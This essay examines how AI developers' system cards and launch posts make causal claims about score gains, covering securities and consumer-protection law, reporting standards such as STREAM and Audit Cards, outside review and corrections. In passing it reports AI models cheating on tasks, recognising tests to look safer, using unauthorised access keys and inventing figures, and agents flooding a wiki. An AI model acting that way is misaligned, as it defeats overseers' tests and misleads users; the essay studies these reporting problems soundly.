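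A developer would risk liability if it told investors that planning had "helped" its model's bug-fixing score rise from 60% to 72% when the model had found most of the extra fixes in the projects' saved history. Investors would have a harder case if the developer published only the scores, in a chart headed "bug fixing". They could argue that the heading made the chart a half-truth, and the company could answer that the scores were correct. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

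Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies too, but a company that sells shares to the public must also file a registration statement, the document in which Anthropic discussed its research-speed threshold. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a material error in this document without proving that the company intended to mislead them. They can also sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required it to include, even if the omission didn't make any statement in the document misleading.

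Forecasts in a registration statement also carry more risk than later ones. Listed companies can usually rely on a safe harbour for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. Courts may still excuse a forecast that the company qualified carefully.

Adding "we believe" to a claim doesn't remove the legal risk. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would expect some basis for it. By the same reasoning, "we believe the gain was primarily due to our new training method" could mislead investors if nobody had compared results with and without the method.

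A misleading system card may support a securities claim even though the company doesn't file it with regulators. In a 1998 case about the drug company Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that technical advertisements in medical journals could support such a claim if market professionals used them to value the company. Analysts similarly read system cards to help value AI developers.

SpaceX, which develops Grok, sold shares to the public in June 2026, as Lyn reports. Google's parent and Meta have been publicly traded for years, so securities law already applies in full to several of the largest developers.

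The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already brought a case against a company that did not disclose how much its product relied on human workers. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and claimed that it removed the need for human order-taking. In January 2025, the SEC found that the vast majority of orders required human help. It imposed no fine, taking into account Presto's cooperation and financial condition.

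### One unsupported sentence

Suppose a developer writes, "Our new model deceives users 80% less often than the last one, primarily due to our new safety training." The 80% is a correct test result, but nobody checked whether the training caused it. The model may instead have become better at recognising tests.

| Law | When it would reach the sentence | What someone would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
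| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | The deception bears on catastrophic risk, or the developer relied on the sentence in applying its framework | The sentence was materially misleading and, under SB 53, insincere or unreasonable |
| EU AI Act | The developer gave it to the Commission in reply to a formal request | It was incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and the developer was at least negligent |
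| FTC's rules on deception | It appeared in marketing, and customers would care about the cause | The developer had no reasonable basis for it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The developer used it to promote its products in California | It was likely to deceive the public |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors would consider it important | The developer knew it was misleading or was reckless, and investors lost money as a result |
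| Section 11 | It appeared in a registration statement | It was untrue or misleading on a material point |

The FTC has the most direct case, because making a claim without evidence is itself the violation. Its main difficulty would be proving materiality. Many customers care that the model deceives them less, not why it does, so the developer could argue that the cause did not matter to them. The FTC could answer that customers may see no improvement if the model only learned to recognise tests.

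Anyone bringing such a case would need internal records showing which experiments the developer ran. Regulators can demand these records, and SB 53 protects employees in risk-related roles who report violations. Outside auditors could also look for them, but audits are still voluntary. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two laws signed in September 2026 regulate who may audit AI companies but don't require the companies to be audited.

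In November, a panel convened by California's governor recommended making independent testing mandatory. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would help outsiders judge claims about what is speeding up research. These proposals are not yet law.

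The developer could avoid most of the legal risk from its explanation by reporting the result alone. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't avoid the subject completely, because SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But they generally don't have to explain publicly why a result improved, so a cautious lawyer might cut even an explanation that the company could support.

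## What would a report have to disclose for its causal claims to be checked?

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting tests of AI models. These would help readers check a score, but none requires developers to give evidence for their explanation of why the score changed, even when they say the change was "primarily due to" one cause.

### What the existing standards require

The most detailed of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew up its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. A developer has to state, for example, how many questions the test contained, who graded the answers, which safeguards were active, how human experts performed, and how long its staff had to consider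 the results before release.

One criterion addresses causes by requiring the developer to report how the score changed under major alternative conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that it didn't test this. These tests ablate the test conditions, so they could show that a better harness raised the score, but not that new training data did. A developer that ran no such tests can still get full marks by explaining why.

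McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example of a good answer for each criterion, and the one for ablations shows how hard this is to get right. An imaginary model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when the resource limit is also raised and the best of five attempts is counted instead of the average. The last step changes two things at once, so readers can't tell how much of the 11.1-point gain came from each. The 5.3-point gain with scaffolding could also be due to chance. Given the stated confidence intervals, two equally good set-ups would differ by that much about 14% of the time.

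Some of STREAM's other criteria would be useful if developers extended them to causal claims. STREAM requires a developer to state what results would have changed its conclusion about risk, whether it recorded this before the test, and whether its staff disagreed about the interpretation. Before running an ablation, a developer could similarly write, "If the model scores above 65% without the new data, we will not credit the data." It could also report, for example, that two of its engineers thought a different change mattered more.

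Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies weren't trying to meet it. For 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and his co-authors counted, at least one report met the requirement in part, and for eight of those at least one met it in full. No report met the other seven. Some of the results by item were:

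| Item | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence intervals for a virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores on that test | Yes | Yes | No |
| An example question | No | No | No |
| Full details of prompts, tools and limits | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would have changed the overall conclusion | No | No | No |

Each company could fill some of the gaps in its reports by disclosing what its rivals already do. The reports were also uneven from one test to another. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's never met more than 5 of 19.

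The virology test also shows how the format of a test can hide an improvement. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at the test. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended asking for all the correct answers. In that harder form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had used an early version with slightly different questions, so the format may not fully explain why the two sets of results differ.

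*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form for listing a model's results, with fields for the languages tested, the benchmark, the metric, the style of prompt and any outside risk assessments. The paper includes a card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, filled in from published information. On that card, six of the 11 ability scores have no stated metric, and the safety section is empty. The card lists a score of 84.8% on MATH-500, a benchmark that an earlier Qwen model could partly reproduce from memory, but the form has no dedicated field for contamination or for the reason a score improved.

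*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. For each result, the database shows whether the published settings are enough to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same score agree. When scores for one model diverge, it lists the settings that differed, such as the number of worked examples in the prompt. These settings are possible confounders, but the database can't show which of them caused the divergence.

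In the database, 96.5% of reported results omit at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a score, so there is no second score to compare it with. Of the 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none. The developers' figure may be too low, because the database might omit settings that appear only deep in a system card.

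Reuel and colleagues also compiled a longer list of good practices from 52 papers. It includes controls for contamination, gaming and evaluation awareness, and evidence for the claims in a report. They included only part of the list in the database because they didn't want to burden developers with fields for information that existing documents don't contain. That is sensible for a tool that has to attract users, but existing documents lack evidence for causal claims.

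The remaining proposal, Audit Cards, mostly concerns the people who run the tests. It requires them to justify their methods, assumptions and interpretation of scores, but not to show what made one model score higher than another.

### What evidence for a cause would include

The following checklist combines parts of these standards with lessons from cases such as PPO, ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No organisation has adopted it.

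| What the developer discloses | What a reader can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The drivers it considered, including any it can't name publicly | See which rival explanations it overlooked |
| The evidence for each driver, including experiments that found no effect | Tell a tested cause from a guess |
| Wording no stronger than that evidence, with the rule for dividing the gain if it writes "primarily" | Check whether the named cause is still the main one under another rule |
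| Scores with cheated passes counted as passes and as failures | Choose the figure that suits the decision |
| Both models' scores in one fixed harness, beside the best score for each | Separate the model from its software |
| The effect of suppressing evaluation awareness in both models, or a statement that nobody measured it | Judge how far a safety gain depends on recognising tests |
| Runs and tests left out, with the reasons | Allow for selection |
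| Regressions, in the summary, with the rates before and after | Learn about them without reading 300 pages |

A developer that doesn't explain a result can leave out the drivers and the evidence for them. The other items apply to any comparison between two models.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly meets the last requirement. The executive summary acknowledges "some regressions" in how the model responds to people who discuss suicide and self-harm, but gives no rates. It reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but omits the most serious decline, Mythos 5's greater tendency to compromise safety research.

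To see what the checklist would change, take an invented sentence from a launch post: "Our new model completes 70% of office tasks, up from 50%, primarily due to our new planning exercises." Suppose the test has 1,000 tasks and the developer runs both models in both the old and the new harness, counting cheated passes as failures:

| | Old harness | New harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 50% | 53% |
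| New model | 63% | 67% |

The new model also cheated on 30 tasks, which is how it reached 70%. The honest gain is 17 points, of which the better model accounts for 13 or 14, depending on whether the developer changes the model or the harness first. The developer then trains two small models, one with the planning exercises and one without, and finds that the exercises supply 4 points of a 9-point gain. The card could report all this as follows:

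> Our new model completed 67% of 1,000 office tasks, up from 50%. The figure is 70% if we count 30 passes that it obtained by cheating. We found no cheating by the old model. The better model accounts for 13 or 14 points of the gain, and a better harness accounts for the rest. In small models, our new planning exercises supplied 4 points of a 9-point gain. We have not tested the exercises at full size, where we also changed the training data and trained for longer. We did not measure whether the model recognised the tasks as tests. We repeated 12 runs that crashed and excluded no runs. On a second office test, the gain was 6 points. The new model completed 71% of scheduling tasks, down from 78%.

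The evidence supports "primarily due to a better model", because the model accounts for well over half the gain whichever change is counted first. If the small models are a fair guide, the exercises account for about 6 of the 17 points, which is too few to support "primarily due to our new planning exercises".

The launch post can be much shorter: "Our new model completes 67% of office tasks, up from 50%, mostly because the model itself is better. New planning exercises helped, but we don't know whether they were the main cause. The new model is worse at scheduling." This version is not as exciting as the original, but customers who rely on it will be less disappointed.

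### When the cause is a secret

A developer may be willing to test a cause but not to reveal it, since a successful training method is valuable to competitors. STREAM addresses a similar problem in biological tests, where some details are dangerous to publish. The developer leaves those details out of the report, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

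A reviewer could do the same for a confidential cause. The published judgement might read, "We saw results with and without the method at two model sizes. The method accounts for more than half of the gain, regardless of the order in which the changes are made."

How much readers should trust such a statement depends on who made it and on what terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed that every evaluation report disclose the evaluators' expertise and background, how the developer chose them, who paid them, what access they had, and who reviewed their work. The researchers looked for this information in 20 reports on leading models. Only three, all by developers, disclosed anything about selection or pay. None of the seven by outside testers, including METR, Apollo and government institutes, did so. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access.

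A reviewer's approval is weaker evidence when the developer can choose which reviews to publish. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of well-supported causal claims and 30% of badly supported ones, and a reader thinks a particular claim is equally likely to be either. The reviewer's approval should raise the reader's confidence that the claim is well supported from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the developer privately consults three such reviewers, who judge independently, and publishes any approval it gets. A well-supported claim is almost certain to get at least one approval, but a badly supported claim has a 66% chance of getting one too, so a published approval should raise the reader's confidence only to 60%. The developer can avoid this by announcing the reviewer before the review begins and agreeing to publish the verdict either way.

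A reviewer who depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Funding from donors or a government removes that reason, but an organisation that studies leading models still can't do its work without access from the companies, which it could lose by giving a harsh verdict. Developers could reduce this pressure by promising access for a fixed period, whatever the reviewer concludes.

The kind of access also limits what a reviewer can find. A reviewer who sees only a summary of the ablations can check little more than the arithmetic. One who has the full experiment records can look for unfavourable results that the summary left out. One who can also request new experiments can test explanations that the developer never considered.

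Outside review can be a much weaker check if the developer has the right to redact the report. When METR investigated Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic redacted evidence but not the main conclusions, so METR's judgement is more credible than it would be if Anthropic could have edited those too. A review agreement could also let the reviewer state whether the redacted evidence strengthens or weakens the conclusion. It could have someone outside the company settle disputes over redactions, because a developer that makes the final decision can remove embarrassing evidence along with the trade secrets.

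Evaluators embedded in the company, with continuous access, could see things that a visiting reviewer would probably miss. They would know which experiments the company planned, including those it abandoned when early results looked bad. They could record the staff's predictions before an ablation finished, and ask for a comparison model while there was still time to train one. A reviewer who arrives after launch mostly has to work with the experiments the company chose to run. But evaluators who spend a year among colleagues they like may become less critical, so they should answer to an outside employer and rotate regularly.

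### Correcting a claim after publication

Some causal claims will turn out to be wrong even after careful testing. Anthropic's June card has a dated changelog that gives the section and the old and new wording for its Vending-Bench correction. Another entry describes the problem only as a "minor error" in the description of one figure's results, so readers have to compare two versions of the card to find out what was wrong. The changelog also mixes corrections with edits that reflect changes to the product. For example, Anthropic rewrote several passages after it altered a safeguard that limits help with developing rival AI models.

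A developer that corrects a causal claim would also need to state the new evidence for the correction. It would be enough to write, "We have replaced 'primarily due to' with 'partly due to', because a later experiment found a smaller effect." The developer should make the same correction in the launch post, since far more people read that than the card.

OpenAI now has rules for disclosing one kind of contrary evidence. In early September 2026, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had already known about the episode. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already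 reported.

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six incidents. In one incident, a model couldn't find the earnings figures a user had requested, searched for them with exposed access keys it didn't have permission to use, and then made the figures up. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often saved findings for its next model's system card.

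The new criteria include "behaviour that challenges a claim in a published safety assessment", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described a similar case, in which a model for long tasks failed in ways its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended internal access and turned the failures into new tests before restoring limited access. If a system card had cited the old tests as evidence of safety, its readers would have needed to know that those tests had missed these failures.

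Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so OpenAI could delay reports of the most serious incidents the longest. A short notice within a few days, stating which published claim is in doubt, would warn readers while the investigation continued.

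The criteria also cover only misbehaviour. If OpenAI credited a safety gain to a new training method and later found that a different change had caused it, the rule wouldn't apply, because no model would have misbehaved. And the process starts with employees, although outsiders uncovered the wiki posts. Dhar and colleagues proposed that every developer provide a form for challenging its claims, name the team responsible, publish deadlines for a response, and correct the report if the challenge succeeds. An outsider who repeated a test and got a different result could use such a form even if nobody at the company had noticed a problem.

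### Objections

The most obvious objection is that these disclosures would take too much work and computing power. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work STREAM requires by asking companies to describe tests they already run, often in a few sentences. Evidence for a cause can require new experiments, and Dhar and colleagues warn against forms that oblige developers to run tests needing too much computing power. But a developer would have to provide this evidence only if it wanted to name a cause. The harness comparison in the office example takes two extra test runs and no training. Training two small models, each with 1% of the computation of the main training run, would add 2% to that computation, or 6% if the developer trained each model three times, which is a modest addition for a company that wants to advertise a new method.

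Time may be harder to find than money. Teams that move straight from one launch to the next, as David Robinson described at OpenAI, won't welcome more experiments before release. They could publish the result at launch, say they haven't yet tested what caused it, and explain the cause in a dated update. Fewer people would read the update, but waiting would do little harm if the launch post hadn't named a cause. Waiting is harder to justify when the cause affects whether the model is safe to release. If a safety score improved, for example, the company should find out before launch whether the model only became better at recognising tests.

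Publishing details can also be dangerous. A sample question about a pathogen might help an attacker, and a description of the clues by which a model recognises tests could end up in the next model's training data. Redaction works reasonably well for the questions, as OpenAI has shown by publishing examples with the sensitive parts removed. A developer can give the clues only to reviewers and publish how much the model's behaviour changed when the developer suppressed its recognition of tests. The size of an effect is rarely dangerous, though competitors could use it to judge which line of research is worth pursuing. Publishing a rough range, confirmed by a reviewer, would reveal less.

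Box-ticking is a more serious problem, because a developer can fill in every field of a form and still mislead. STREAM grades only the reporting, so badly designed tests can get full marks if the developer describes them thoroughly. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking concrete questions, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. Concrete questions would also help with causal claims. "We considered other factors" is nearly impossible to check, but an employee or reviewer could contradict "we did not run the old model in the new harness." Reuel and colleagues chose not to give grades, so companies have no total score to chase, but they can also ignore gaps in their reporting more easily.

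Companies may suffer for disclosing incidents candidly. OpenAI warned that its six reports weren't a complete account and didn't show how often such incidents occur. News outlets still called them "rogue AI incidents" and "misadventures" in headlines, and Hindustan Times described the disclosure as "surely an attempt to come across as responsible". A rival that published nothing got no such headlines that day. Executives who see this will be less willing to approve the next disclosure.

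Publishing rates would offer some protection against misreading, since a count alone can lead readers to assume the worst. OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model had edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, which would be alarming in 1,000 summaries but much less so in 100 million. It would also help if every large developer had to answer the same questions, so that refusing to answer was as visible as a bad result. Until then, customers can ask a developer that reports no regressions whether it looked for any.
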